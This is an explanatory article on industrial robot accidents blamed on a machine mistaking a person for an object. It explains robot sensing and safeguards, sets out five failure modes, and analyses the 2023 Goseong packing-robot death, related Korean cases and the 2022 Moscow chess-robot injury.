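# Robot injuries blamed on mistaking a person for an object

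## How robots sense people, and five ways they miss them

An industrial robot is a programmable machine, usually an arm, that moves parts, tools or goods. Robots have injured and killed people while doing their ordinary work, and news reports often say that the robot mistook a person for an object. A robot can make that mistake only if it has some way of telling people from objects. Some robots do, such as driverless cars, which use cameras and software to classify what is around them as pedestrians, vehicles and so on. Many factory robots don't, so accidents involving them need a different explanation and usually a different fix.

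### The loop that does the work

A pick-and-place robot moves objects from one spot to another. ManualsLib's *Sample Programs*, a page from a robot manual, gives a complete 18-line program for one. The robot waits at a standby position until a sensor changes from 0 to 1, which means a workpiece has arrived. It moves to the feed position, an air cylinder lowers the gripper, the gripper closes, and the cylinder rises one second later. The robot then carries the workpiece to the mounting position and releases it the same way, and the program jumps back to its first line.

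This program reads three inputs. Two come from limit switches that show whether the air cylinder is up or down. The third is a single digit from the workpiece sensor, and it is the program's only information about anything outside the machine. If the digit is 1, the arm moves to the feed position and the gripper closes. Nothing in the program represents a person, and it doesn't check whether the thing at the feed position is a workpiece.

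A sensor of this sort is a process sensor, which serves the robot's task. More elaborate systems keep more detailed records, but still only of parts. In Epson's *Sample Program* for a robot that picks from a moving conveyor, one task waits for a part to trip a sensor and adds it to a queue, while another checks the queue and sends the robot once an entry reaches the pickup area. The queue records every entry as a part, so a worker's sleeve that tripped the sensor would be recorded as one too.

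### Sensors and safeguards that stop the machine

A safety sensor, by contrast, detects people or obstacles and stops the machine, and its maker builds it to a stated reliability. Both kinds of sensor can use the same physics. A light beam across a conveyor can count boxes or protect fingers, but the two uses differ in what the signal does and how much can go wrong before it fails.

Engineers deliberately separate a robot's safety system from the program that runs its production task. *Industrial robots* (2015), a guide from DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers, warns that the production program does not normally meet the safety requirements and calls for an independent protection system that can override it. That system has two channels, which monitor each other so that a single fault cannot disable the safety function, according to the *Safety FAQ* from Universal Robots,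 a Danish maker of robot arms. Some sensors also test themselves. *Robotic Safeguarding Devices Embody Higher Functionality At Lower Cost*, an article from the automation trade association A3, says that light curtains check their own sensing elements more actively than pressure mats do, because the bending of a mat is hard to simulate.

The common devices are simple. ISHN's *Machine safeguarding for robotics* describes a light curtain as a set of infrared beams across an entrance; when something blocks a beam, the control circuit sends the machine a stop signal. A pressure mat also sends a stop signal when someone steps on it. A safety laser scanner uses a rotating mirror to send out short pulses of light, then times the reflections to measure the distance to whatever is there. It scans in two dimensions, as Process Online's *Electrosensitive protective devices for safe machines* notes, so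 it does not detect an arm stretched out above the flat slice of the room it covers. A bumper is a switch on the edge of a machine, often a mobile one, and works only on contact.

None of these devices identifies what it detects. A light curtain gives the same signal for a forearm and a plank, and both stop the machine. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, says in its *Machine Guarding eTool* that the machine must be able to stop before the worker's hand reaches the danger area, so the curtain's position depends on the machine's stopping time and the speed of a hand. If the machine can stop in time, failing to distinguish a person from a box does no harm. The same failure in the conveyor's box sensor can break a wrist, because that sensor's signal allows movement instead of stopping it.

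Because goods have to move in and out of a guarded area, factories use muting, which switches off a presence-sensing device for part of the robot's cycle so that a pallet, for example, can pass. While a light curtain is muted, it doesn't protect a person who slips in beside the pallet.

Some cameras use software called a classifier, which assigns each image or part of an image to one of a list of classes, such as person, box or forklift. A classifier can therefore distinguish a person from an object, which a light beam cannot, but it can also mistake one for the other. Other cameras simply detect anything entering a zone, much as a light curtain does, and DGUV counts camera systems among protective devices. But the guide found that robot installations mainly used light beams, light curtains and laser scanners, and those are still the devices to expect around an ordinary factory arm.

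After detection, a safeguard can halt the robot automatically, which is called a protective stop. An emergency stop is triggered by a person, typically by pressing a red button. Robot makers warn against relying on the button for protection. Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* rules it out as a safeguard because it requires a manual action, and the person under the arm may be unable to press it. A protective stop may also end by itself. According to MiR's *Types of stop*, a manual page for a mobile robot, the machine resumes two seconds after an object leaves the field that its laser scanner protects.

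Other safeguards work without detecting people. A fence keeps people out of reach, and an interlock on the gate prevents the robot from running while the gate is open. When someone has to stand inside the fence to set up or program the robot, it moves slowly and only while that person holds an enabling switch halfway down. Letting go of the switch stops the robot, and so does clenching it in fright. Force-limited robots are expected to come into contact with people, but they work with so little speed and force that a touch should not injure, and they stop if the force passes a set limit. The limits come from standards and vary with the part of the body. Even so, OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for the agency's inspectors, cautions that robots with payloads as low as three kilograms can do very dangerous work, and that contact with the face, temples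 or throat should not happen at all.

### Five failures

All of this can go wrong in at least five ways, and it helps to have a name for each.

*Absent sensing* means that the machine had no working way to detect people during the movement that caused the harm. For example, a stacking arm in an unfenced corner swings round at its usual speed and hits a cleaner standing there. The term applies whether someone switched the sensor off or the machine never had one.

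A *false trigger* occurs when a process sensor reacts to a person, or to something a person holds, and starts the task. For example, a visitor's umbrella might break the beam at a packing station and cause the gripper to come down for a carton. OSHA's manual records a similar accident. A worker from a service company cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor sent its signal, and the robot resumed its programmed path and struck the worker. The sensor reacted to the clean reflector rather than to the worker, but the worker's own action set the arm moving. OSHA's list of possible causes includes servicing during automatic operation, insufficient safeguarding and a failure to consider locking out the power, but not misidentification.

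A *blind zone* is a place within the machine's reach that its safety sensors do not cover. For example, a fitter might be crouching behind a cabinet, inside the light curtain, when a colleague who cannot see him presses the reset button. *Electro-sensitive protective devices*, by the sensor manufacturer Leuze, lists reaching over, crawling under and stepping behind a curtain as the usual ways past it, which require additional guards or a restart interlock. Sensors mounted on the machine itself can also leave gaps. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, 2019) describes a warehouse worker who was probably under the forks of a driverless forklift, out of its sensor's path, when it moved again and killed him.

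In a *wrong class* failure, the sensors register a person or a contact, but the software labels it as something else. For example, a warehouse camera picks up a stooping worker in a brown jacket, and the software labels the worker as a "parcel".

An *outdated state* is a picture of the scene that was true a moment earlier but no longer is when the machine acts on it. For example, a camera photographs an empty tray, a worker leans over to straighten it, and the arm arrives half a second later. The design of queues like the one in Epson's program allows this failure, because an entry records only that something passed the sensor some time ago. Good tracking updates the entry's position as the belt moves, but it does not detect a hand that has since come between the part and the gripper.

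These failures can occur together. When a false trigger starts a machine and nothing stops it, the reason it isn't stopped is often missing sensors or a blind zone. In the reflector accident, the sensor's signal started the robot, and OSHA's possible causes include the insufficient safeguarding that let it reach the worker.

### One hand, five accidents

Suppose a robot is lifting boxes from a conveyor when a worker reaches over the belt and the gripper closes on her hand. The injury is the same in every row of this table, and the headline would probably be the same too.

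| Failure | How the gripper came to close on the hand | The repair that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Absent sensing | A box arrived as usual. Nothing near the belt could detect a person. | Install a light curtain or a fence, or restore the one that someone disabled. |
| False trigger | The belt was empty. Her sleeve broke the beam that reports boxes. | Choose a start condition that a sleeve cannot meet, such as a broken beam together with the weight of a box. |
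| Blind zone | A light curtain guarded the front of the belt. She reached in from the side. | Close the gap with another sensor or a panel. |
| Wrong class | An overhead camera picked up her hand. The software labelled it as part of a box. | Retrain the classifier, or make the robot stop for anything doubtful. |
| Outdated state | The camera took its picture before she reached in. The arm then moved without a second look. | Check the scene again during the movement, and shorten the delay. |

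A repair from the wrong row can cost a lot and achieve nothing. Retraining is useless on a machine that has no camera. If the picture was out of date, a better classifier will label the old picture more accurately, but the arm will still come down. Requiring the machine to detect a box's weight as well as a broken beam before it starts prevents it from starting on an empty belt, but doesn't protect a hand that arrives with a box.

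A good fence would have prevented all five accidents, and this is the main reason factories put robots behind fences. But some jobs need a person at the belt. Force limiting would also have softened the blow in each case, without the robot having to identify anything. It only suits robots that can do their work gently, though, and a gripper that has to hold a heavy box may not be able to.

### What "confident" can mean

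Accounts of robot accidents sometimes describe the machine as sure of its mistake. For a classifier, this means that it assigned high confidence to the wrong class. The software computes a raw score for each class on its list and usually converts the scores into shares that add up to one. To do this, it raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. If a hand on a conveyor gets raw scores of 6 for "box", 2 for "person" and 1 for "empty belt", the shares are about 98%, 2% and less than 1%, so the classifier labels the hand a box with 98% confidence.

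The confidence figure measures how far "box" outscored the other classes on the list, not how often the software is right. A maker can test whether labels reported at 98% are correct about 98 times in 100, but the arithmetic doesn't guarantee it. The shares also add up to one whatever classes are on the list, so if the list contains only "box" and "empty belt", the software has to count a hand as one or the other.

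Even when the classifier is highly confident in "box", what the robot does next depends on a rule the designers chose. A rule that follows the top label sends the gripper down. A rule that stops the arm whenever the share for "person" exceeds 1% would have protected the hand, even with the same classifier and the same wrong label, but it would also have caused many needless stops. So when a wrong label leads to an injury, the rule deserves as much scrutiny as the label.

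A simple trigger has no measure of doubt. The workpiece sensor in the 18-line program outputs only 1 or 0, so it cannot signal "probably a box". The arm moves at its programmed speed regardless. The machine makes no judgement about what triggered the sensor, though an onlooker may take its movement for certainty.

"It mistook him for a box" is literally true of the wrong class failure. It is only figuratively true of a false trigger, in which a person sets off the response meant for a box but the machine has no representation of either. It does not fit the other three failures. With absent sensing or a blind zone, the machine did not detect the person at all, and with an outdated state, it may have correctly detected a box earlier but acted on that information too late. To tell these failures apart after an accident, investigators need evidence of what the machine sensed and when. If the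 machine had a classifier, this means camera images, labels and scores; otherwise, it means the time at which a sensor switched from 0 to 1.

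## The packing-robot death in Goseong, South Korea, 2023

On the evening of 7 November 2023, an industrial robot crushed a man to death at a paprika sorting plant in Goseong, a county in South Gyeongsang province, South Korea. News outlets in several countries reported that the robot had mistaken him for a box of vegetables. But on 9 November the Associated Press reported that, according to local police, the man was carrying a box that had probably triggered the robot. The two accounts differ on what the robot's sensor reacted to, and neither explains why nothing stopped the arm.

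### The evening of 7 November

According to Kim's Associated Press report, *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*, the plant packages bell peppers and other vegetables for export and used two pick-and-place robots. One of them, which lifted boxes of bell peppers onto pallets, killed a man in his forties. He worked for a robot company, which had sent him to examine the machine. At about 7:45 pm, while he was checking whether the robot's sensor worked, its gripper crushed his face and chest. Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* attributes the time to the Goseong police.

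The plant had planned a test run of the robot for 6 November but postponed it to 8 November because of problems with the sensor, according to the BBC's *Man crushed to death by robot in South Korea*. The man was therefore at work the day before the postponed test. TechInformed, a trade publication, reports that the robot needed testing because the plant had changed its workflow to make the robot more efficient.

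Reports differ on the date of the accident. The BBC and the Independent article *South Korea robot crushes man to death* (Sarkar, 2023) put it late on Wednesday, which would be 8 November. Kim and Asia Business Daily put it on Tuesday 7 November. Tuesday is almost certainly right, because the South Korean news agency Yonhap reported the death on Wednesday, and foreign outlets working from Yonhap could easily have confused the two days. Reports also differ on whether the man's employer made the robot arm (BBC) or installs industrial robots (Kim), though one company may well do both.

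Accounts of the injury also vary. Asia Business Daily reported that police believed the gripper had lifted him. The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot*, a story from the news agency AFP, reports that the arm pushed his upper body down against the conveyor belt, and Kim describes it snatching him and pressing him there. An ordinary picking cycle includes all of these movements, and someone leaning over the pickup point would meet the downward one first. Crushing injuries to the face and chest would be expected from that movement, and the robot could cause them by running its normal cycle with a person in the way.

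### Two accounts from the police

The mistaken-identity account came out on Wednesday 8 November. Asia Business Daily reported that police believed the sensor had recognised the man as a box. AFP, citing a Yonhap report that cited the police, wrote that the robot "appears to have malfunctioned and identified the man as a box".

The account that the man was carrying a box came a day later, when two officers spoke to the Associated Press. Kang Jin-gi, who headed the investigations department at the Goseong police station, said on the record that the robot was not an advanced one with artificial intelligence, but a machine that simply picks up boxes and puts them on pallets. The other officer asked not to be named because he had no authority to talk to reporters. He said it was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box." He said the robot's sensors were designed to identify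 boxes, and security video showed the man moving near the robot with a box in his hands, which had likely triggered it.

The carried-box account deserves more weight because it cites the video, while the earlier account offers only a belief. It isn't conclusive, since the officer who gave it was anonymous and said "likely", and the police were still looking into technical defects. Kang's statement, the only one from a named source, doesn't rule out much by itself, because a simple sensor can react to a person as easily as an advanced sensor can.

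The two accounts are closer than the headlines suggest. In both, a sensor meant for boxes sent a signal and the arm carried out its routine for boxes. They differ only on whether the sensor detected the man's body or correctly detected the box he was holding.

### Which failure fits

The headlines described a wrong class failure, which requires a classifier. The police did not mention a classifier, but they did not explicitly rule one out. "Designed to identify boxes" could describe a camera that recognises cartons or a simple light beam across the belt, and none of the reports specifies the type of sensor. Even if it was a camera with a classifier, it would have been correct to report a box, because the man was holding one up to it.

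A false trigger is a much better explanation, because it matches the carried-box account exactly and also allows for the possibility that the man's body tripped a simple sensor. An accident in Western Australia shows that such a trigger requires little ability to identify objects. *Safety alert 06/2013* (2013), from the state safety regulator WorkSafe WA, describes a machine operator at a fertiliser factory who accidentally activated a light sensor. The arm of a palletising robot, which stacks goods on pallets, then moved and trapped him against the steel rollers of the pickup station, and he died. The alert does not suggest that the robot mistook him for a sack.

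Checking a box sensor makes this kind of accident more likely than ordinary work does, because the obvious test is to show the sensor a box, which also signals a robot in automatic mode to start picking. The man may have been carrying the box to test the sensor, and if so, the sensor was working. The police did not explain why he had the box.

A defective sensor could also have started the arm with nothing in front of it. The postponed test and AFP's word "malfunctioned" give this some support. But police told Kim that early evidence pointed more to human error than to a problem with the machine, and the video shows an ordinary cause for the movement. A faulty sensor may still be why the man was standing there.

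None of this explains why the arm kept moving. The reports mention no light curtain, scanner or pressure mat. If the robot had none, or if someone had switched it off for the check, the accident involved a lack of sensing as well as a false trigger. If the robot did have one and the man had already passed it, he was in a blind zone.

The robot could have acted on outdated information only if there was a delay between the sensor signal and the arm's movement. For example, the man might have put the box on the belt and still been leaning over it when the arm came down a few seconds later. Nothing in the reports suggests this, but the video and the controller's record of the sensor signal, if it kept one, could show whether it happened.

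### What should have stood between the man and the arm

Cutting the power to the arm would have prevented the death, whichever account is right. South Korea's *Rules on Occupational Safety and Health Standards*, in an English translation from the robot maker Hyundai Robotics, has three articles on industrial robots, divided by what people are doing near the machine.

| Article | When it applies | What the employer must do |
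|---|---|---|
| 222 | Someone is teaching the robot, meaning setting or checking its movements, within its range | Set guidelines on arm speed, signals between workers and restarting after a fault; make sure that the worker or a watcher can stop the robot at once; mark the start switch |
| 223 | The robot is operating normally | Put up a fence at least 1.8 metres high; where a conveyor prevents this, install a safety mat or a light-based protective device |
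| 224 | Someone is repairing, inspecting, adjusting or cleaning the robot within its range | Make sure that the robot can be stopped, and keep others off the start switch, for example by locking it or hanging a sign on it |

Article 223 describes a robot like the one in Goseong almost exactly, since a machine that picks from a conveyor needs an opening in its fence. The article allows lower fences where height makes no difference to the danger, and it exempts robots that the labour minister accepts as meeting Korean or international standards. It does not apply to the work that Articles 222 and 224 cover. A technician who goes inside the fence to inspect a sensor is no longer protected by it, and Article 224 applies instead. If his work requires the robot to be running, Article 224 requires the employer to take the measures in Article 222.

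The lock on the start switch prevents a colleague from starting the robot, but it doesn't protect the technician from a false trigger if someone has left the robot in automatic mode. The robot has then already received its start command and will move when its sensor signals that a box is there. A sign on the switch gives even less protection. The technician is protected when the robot has stopped and its motors have no power. He can usually still check a sensor in that state, because the controller can keep reading its signal.

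Some checks need the arm powered and moving, such as testing whether the gripper goes to the right place after the sensor's signal. For these, the technician can stand outside the fence and let the belt bring the box. If he must be inside, he can run the arm slowly while holding an enabling switch.

Hyundai Robotics' page also gives the official inspection standards for industrial robots, which are stricter about automatic mode. If a person enters the protected area, the robot must make a protective stop. Starting automatic mode must require a separate action outside that area. Gates need an interlock that makes the machine safe before anyone can reach it, and the robot must not be able to start until the gate is closed and locked. At openings for goods, barriers must keep workers from reaching the dangerous points, or the installation needs extra protective devices.

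In an installation that met all these requirements, a man could hardly have stood holding a box within reach of an arm in automatic mode. It seems likely that some protection was missing or switched off, perhaps because of the changed workflow and the upcoming test, or that he entered through the conveyor opening. The reports don't say whether the robot had a fence or a gate interlock, or whether anyone had cut its power.

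Investigators elsewhere have found such gaps. In the Western Australian case, nobody had isolated the power before the operator went in. Someone had also added an unguarded gate to the perimeter fence after the robot went into service, and people could squeeze through a gap in the fence without setting off a safety device. An older death in South Gyeongsang, like the one in Goseong, happened during a sensor check. *재해사례연구* (2002), a set of accident case studies in a Korean safety magazine, describes a worker who stepped between two presses after the robot that moved parts between them had stopped. The worker was checking whether a proximity sensor worked when the robot suddenly moved and struck the worker's head. The magazine lists the live main power and the worker's lack of experience among the causes, and recommends locking out the power, putting up a fence and fitting an interlock to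 its gate.

Given these cases, "human error" is a weak explanation for the death in Goseong. The man may have made a mistake by walking up to a live robot with a box, but carrying boxes is predictable in a plant full of them, and Article 222 expressly includes mistakes in operating the robot among the dangers the employer must prevent. Who counts as the employer here is a separate question, since the man worked for the robot company and the plant belonged to an agricultural export complex.

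The news coverage found does not report the outcome of the police inquiry or of any labour ministry inquiry, though Korean records may contain one. The account of what caused the death is therefore based on what officers told reporters in the first two days.

### Pyeongtaek, and Goseong again

Another South Korean case does have a known legal outcome. Kim's report mentions that a robot beside a conveyor belt crushed a worker to death in 2022 at a milk factory in Pyeongtaek, near Seoul. This is probably the April 2022 accident at Maeil Dairies' Pyeongtaek plant, since the town, year and industry match. Asia Business Daily's *Maeil Dairies Cleared of Serious Accident Charges* describes the machine as an automatic supplier of pallets, or milk crates, located outside the factory building. The machine caught a worker in his thirties, who died the same afternoon.

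The authorities investigated the company under the Serious Accidents Punishment Act, which allows owners and managers to be punished for failing to set up a safety management system. On 24 January 2025 prosecutors decided they had too little evidence to charge the chief executive, and they also cleared three safety managers. They reasoned that nobody could have foreseen the accident because the worker had approached the machine by an abnormal route, through a narrow inlet for pallets.

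A safety engineer might draw the opposite conclusion from the same inlet. The inspection standards for robots require barriers or extra protective devices at openings for materials because people get in that way. It is unclear whether those standards covered this machine, which may not have legally counted as a robot. The prosecutors were deciding whether to hold individuals criminally responsible, which requires more than showing that a better barrier would have helped. Their decision does not settle what the machine could sense, and nobody seems to have claimed that it misidentified the man as a crate.

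In September 2026 a robot that loads pallets fatally injured another man in Goseong county, at a factory of the food company Ottogi SF. According to 설 (2026), in *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망* for the news site iNews24, staff stopped the robot when a problem arose during a loading test. They dealt with the problem, told the workers to leave and restarted the robot without noticing that one man was still inside, tidying the goods on a pallet. It crushed his upper body, and he died four days later. *로봇에 압착된 40대 작업자 끝내 숨져* (Seoul Shinmun, 2026) reports that he had gone underneath the robot to inspect it, and that others apparently thought he had left because a colleague had come out first.

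So it was people, rather than the robot, who held a mistaken belief about a person in this accident. Their mistake would have been harmless if the start switch had been locked and the man inside had kept the key. The labour ministry found that nobody had applied the lock and warning sign required for repair and inspection, according to *오뚜기 계열사 끼임사고..안전조치 미흡 정황* (최, 2026), a report for the regional broadcaster KNN. The dead man normally drove a forklift, and at the end of September 2026 the police and the ministry were still investigating how he came to be working on the robot.

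### How the box story lasted

The claim that the robot mistook the man for a box in the 2023 death circulated for a day before other explanations appeared, and it became less qualified as news outlets repeated it. AFP wrote that the robot had "apparently" failed to tell the man from the boxes. The BBC included "reports say" in its opening sentence, then described the arm as confusing him for a box of vegetables. The Independent stated the confusion as fact in its headline, although the only expert in its article, the roboticist Christopher Atkeson of Carnegie Mellon University, talked about robots' limited sensing and didn't mention mistaken identity.

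The police denial also reached a wide audience, and CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023) carried both officers' statements. But the denial did not replace the earlier story. On 10 November, a day after the denial, the American radio station KSTE still reported that the machine had mistaken the man for a box of vegetables. KSTE's *Worker crushed to death by industrial robot* (2023) cites the BBC for part of its information. TechInformed printed both accounts in one article without saying which was right. It began with the robot that "mistook" a man for a box and ended its account of the accident with the officer's statement that this clearly hadn't happened.

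The story has lasted longest in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms linked to artificial intelligence, which lists the death as number 599. In December 2026 the entry, titled *インシデント 599* in its Japanese version, still said that the robot had reportedly failed to distinguish the man from boxes of produce. It relied on reports in the Guardian and the Telegraph, which both gave that account. The entry describes the man as an employee of the distribution centre, although the police said that a robot company employed him. It also refers to an AI system by an unknown developer, and an automatic classification names AI as the main cause, under "lack of capability or robustness". The head of the police investigation said that the machine had no AI in it, but counts of AI accidents based on the database will include it.

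## The chess robot that broke a child's finger in Moscow, 2022

On 19 July 2022, a robot arm playing chess against children at the Moscow Chess Open caught a seven-year-old boy's finger and broke it. One explanation was that the robot mistook the finger for a chess piece. But the boy had just put a piece on the square where the arm came down, so the arm could have caught his finger without mistaking it for anything. The robot in Goseong could likewise have caught a man without mistaking him for an object, since he was holding a box in front of it.

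### The exhibition

The robot was playing several opponents at once in a simultaneous exhibition. Assembly, a manufacturing magazine, describes a six-axis tabletop arm with a two-finger gripper, playing three people. It was a standard industrial arm adapted to move chess pieces, according to BusinessGhana's *Chess robot breaks seven year old's finger during tournament in Russia*. The Washington Post's *Chess-playing robot breaks finger of 7-year-old boy during match* (2022) cites the Russian news outlet Baza, which counted the boy among Moscow's 30 best players under the age of nine.

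The Moscow Chess Federation had rented the robot for the event. Konstantin Kosteniuk, the father of former women's world champion Alexandra Kosteniuk, designed it, according to McGourty's *Chess robot breaks boy's finger* on chess24. Sergey Smagin, a vice-president of the federation, said the robot had played people for 15 years without such an incident, as The Moscow Times' *Russian Chess-Playing Robot Breaks Child Prodigy's Finger* (2022) reports.

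Angelova and McCluskey (2022), in *Chess-playing robot breaks boy's finger at Moscow tournament*, date the accident to Tuesday, 19 July. CBS News' *Chess-playing robot breaks 7-year-old boy's finger during match in Russia* and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 241* date it to Thursday, 21 July. Baza published a video of the accident that Thursday, which probably explains the later date.

Freeing the boy took about 15 seconds, according to The Washington Times (2022). The Associated Press' *Chess-playing robot breaks child's finger at Moscow event* (2022) describes four adults struggling to free him, and Information Age's *Chess robot broke finger of child opponent* (2022) says the robot's minders were frantically pressing buttons on a tablet. He played again the next day and finished the tournament in a cast, while volunteers wrote down his moves. ChessTech's *Robot squeezes finger* (2022)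 calls the fracture a false report but gives no source. Sergey Lazarev, president of the Moscow federation, told the news agency TASS that the robot had broken the finger, and his statement and the cast make a fracture much more likely than not.

### A capture in two steps

A person can capture a chess piece in one movement, by lifting the enemy piece and setting down their own with the same hand. A robot with one gripper has to make two trips:

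1. The arm grips the enemy piece, lifts it and puts it down beside the board.
2. The arm goes to its own piece, which is still on its old square, picks it up, carries it to the captured piece's square and lets go.

The robot captured by removing the opponent's piece and then placing its own, so the square was empty between the two steps. McGourty reports that the robot removed a piece from d1, a square on White's back row, and the boy recaptured there, forgetting that the robot still had to put its own piece on the square. A strong player often knows the reply to a capture before the opponent has finished the move.

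This gap occurs in every capture the robot makes, and it is easy to misread. The arm lets go of a piece once in an ordinary move but twice in a capture, which ends only after the second release. A child used to ordinary moves would therefore think his turn had come after the first.

### Placing a piece or gripping one

Accounts of the video differ on what the arm was doing when it came back down. Nerdist describes a robot that hadn't finished its turn, with the arm and the boy's hand ending up on the same square. If that is right, the program had recorded d1 as empty and sent the arm back there with the robot's own piece. The record would have been correct when the arm left the square but outdated when it returned.

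In The Washington Times's account of the same moment, the robot moved to take the piece the boy had set down and grabbed his finger instead. Mitchell (2022), an electronics engineer, suggests in *Chess robot breaks child's finger in clear sore loser move* that the robot's sensing system could have detected the piece the boy moved and wrongly passed it to the routine for picking pieces up while he was still holding it. Another possibility is that the program checks whether a square is empty before placing a piece there, and repeats the removal if it finds one. Both would be false triggers, because a signal about a chess piece would have sent the gripper to a child's hand.

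Silicon UK's *Chess-Playing Robot Breaks Boy's Finger* reports Smagin's remark that the robot was apparently trying to pick up another piece. This fits the first account as well as the second, because a robot halfway through a capture still has to pick up its own piece.

The gripper is a better clue. It comes down closed around a piece and opens to place it, but comes down open and closes to take one. Either movement could trap a finger, but placing would be more likely to pin it against the board or a neighbouring piece, whereas taking would squeeze it between the jaws. Baza wrote that the robot squeezed the boy's index finger hard, and Assembly reports that the gripper closed on it, which makes a false trigger somewhat more likely. This evidence is weak, though, because people use "grabbed" loosely about any machine that traps someone, and none of the reports mentions whether the gripper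 was carrying a piece on its way down.

A sharp frame of the video might settle that point. The footage already shows that the boy moved after the robot had removed the captured piece, and that adults had to pull him free. Investigators would need the controller's log to learn what the program had recorded for d1 or which command the arm was carrying out, and nobody seems to have published that log.

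Monash Lens' *A robot breaks a seven-year-old's finger* gives the third explanation, that the robot mistook the finger for a piece, as one account among others. Ryan Calo, a professor at the University of Washington, gave a similar explanation in Michigan Public's *Are robots masters of strategy, and also grudges?* (2022). Calo thought that the robot was going for a chess piece and got the boy's hand instead, and that its programmers should have made it recognise the difference between a thumb and a pawn. The robot could have grabbed the hand without misidentifying it, since the finger and the piece were in the same place. Calo's criticism of the programmers also assumes that the robot had some means of detecting a thumb.

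### How the robot read the board

The best description of the robot's sensing system was published twelve years before the accident. New Atlas' *'Chess Terminator' robot takes on former champ Kramnik in blitz match* explains that Kosteniuk's robot had no optical device. It was connected to the board, and sensors in the pieces let it detect when someone moved one. A bare finger produces no signal on a board like that, so the software has nothing to classify as either a person or an object.

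An event in June 2010 suggests that the robot had little information even about the pieces. The Moscow Times' *Dvorkovich, Chess Robot Go 1-1* reports that the robot started a game with its king and queen on each other's squares and soon lost the queen. The program presumably assumed the normal starting position and tracked only changes. In the same session, the arm froze mid-move with a pawn in its gripper.

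The 2022 robot may not have worked the same way as the 2010 machine. The earlier one had a three-pronged gripper and the later one had two fingers, so Kosteniuk had either changed at least that part or built another robot. Mitchell assumes the 2022 robot had a camera pointed at the board, but BusinessGhana lists an overhead camera among the features that could have prevented the accident. It concludes that the machine was apparently designed only to identify and move chess pieces, not to respond to a hand.

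The robot's makers have not publicly explained the accident. It is not publicly known whether the robot used a sensor board or a camera in 2022, whether it could detect hands, how hard its gripper could close, or whether it had a force limit. It may have had a safeguard that failed or that someone had switched off. The video suggests that the robot had no working function to open the gripper when it met unexpected resistance. With such a function, the adults would not have needed to pull and press buttons for 15 seconds.

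### Kramnik's hand, 2010

In November 2010 Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, played the robot at an event in Moscow while Magnus Carlsen, then the top-rated player, watched. Kramnik pushed one pawn only halfway, leaving it between two squares. Chess in Translation's *Kramnik and the robot* (2010) jokingly records the move as "a6.5" and notes that it made the robot freeze for a while. The sensors were reporting a position that doesn't exist in chess, so the program had no move to make.

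Later in the game the robot paused again, and Kramnik held out his hand to offer a draw. The robot played on, and McGourty writes that Kramnik had to pull his hand away very fast. New Atlas reports that the arm very nearly took his hand off and blames the lack of any optical device. A reader commenting under that article called this "not even remotely true", so the arm may not have come that close. Kramnik was unhurt, and the game ended in a draw.

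The near miss revealed two problems that mattered in 2022. The robot could stand still while only waiting for its program to continue, so a person near it was not safe. It also responded to a misplaced pawn, which is why Kramnik's trick worked, but only because the pawn was part of the game. It did not respond to his hand, which was in far more danger. Anyone who watched that game could have foreseen an opponent reaching over the board at the wrong moment. It would have been a good time to add a sensor for hands, but no report mentions that anyone did.

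### Blaming the child

Officials first pointed to the boy's behaviour. Smagin told Baza that there are "certain safety rules and the child, apparently, violated them". He also called the robot "absolutely safe" and the accident a coincidence. Lazarev told TASS that the boy should have given the robot time to respond but hurried, and that the federation had "nothing to do with the robot". According to Information Age, Lazarev also said the children had been told to wait until the robot finished its moves.

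Lazarev also conceded that the operators had apparently overlooked some flaws and would have to think about strengthening protection. Smagin conceded that the robot might need an additional protection system. He also said that children apparently needed further warnings, which implies that the existing warning had not been enough.

The boy does seem to have broken the rule, if he had heard it. But a rule that protects a child only if he is patient is a poor safeguard, especially in chess. Smagin suggested that the boy was in time trouble, meaning short of time on the clock. If so, the exhibition relied on a seven-year-old to wait while putting him under pressure to move quickly. Adults at work are not reliably patient around robots either. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) cites earlier studies of industrial robot accidents, which found that many people don't take the time to observe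 safety precautions and that even a normal robot movement may surprise an inattentive operator.

Outside experts mostly blamed the adults. In an interview for *Why did this chess-playing robot break a child's finger?* (Smith, 2022), AI researcher Toby Walsh said that the child replied faster than the program allowed for. He blamed the people who built the robot and turned it on at the tournament. BusinessGhana reverses Smagin's accusation, arguing that the designers violated safety rules by creating a machine that could inadvertently hurt people.

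Liability may also depend on whether the user did something the maker did not intend. Monash Lens examines the case under Australian consumer law, which did not apply in Moscow. Under that law, the manufacturer would ordinarily be liable but could argue that the consumer had used the product in an unintended way. That argument would be hard to make about a recapture in a chess game. Lazarev said the boy's parents wanted to contact the prosecutor's office, but the news coverage does not report the outcome.

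### What a risk assessment would have required

A risk assessment sets out who will be near a machine, what they might do there (including things they were told not to do), and how badly the machine could hurt them. No assessment for the Moscow exhibition is public, and it is unclear whether anyone made one.

The designers could have found most of the answers in the robot's own history. Its opponents included small children, one of whom was also seven when she said in June 2010 that she had recently played it. Opponents could be expected to move out of turn, because in a return match at an event that month, the three players agreed to move simultaneously to exploit the time the arm needed to turn from board to board. Kalmykova (2010), in *Chess grand masters outsmart robot*, presents this as human resourcefulness. The designers also could not count on people dodging. The grandmaster Alexander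 Grischuk jerked back whenever a rival robot from the German maker KUKA moved close to him in a 2012 match, according to Mukhamedov (2012), in *Chesska defends World Champion title for Robot Chess*, but a child absorbed in a game may not. An industrial arm can easily break a finger, and a child leaning over the board also puts his face within its reach.

Safety engineers then work in a fixed order: they try to remove the danger through design, add guards and sensors, and rely on instructions only for whatever risk is left. Of these measures, the reports mention only the instruction to wait at the exhibition. The next table compares it with other measures under both accounts of the accident.

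| Measure | If the arm was placing its own piece | If the arm was gripping the boy's piece |
|---|---|---|
| Tell players to wait | Works only if the child remembers, and can tell when the move is over | Same |
| Check that the square is empty before coming down | Helps if the boy's piece is already there | Does not help, because the arm is going there to get a piece |
| Start no reply until the player presses the clock | Does not help, because the robot is finishing its own move | Helps if the boy's move set off a reply |
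| Stop the arm when a hand crosses the edge of the board | Helps if the arm can stop in time | Same |
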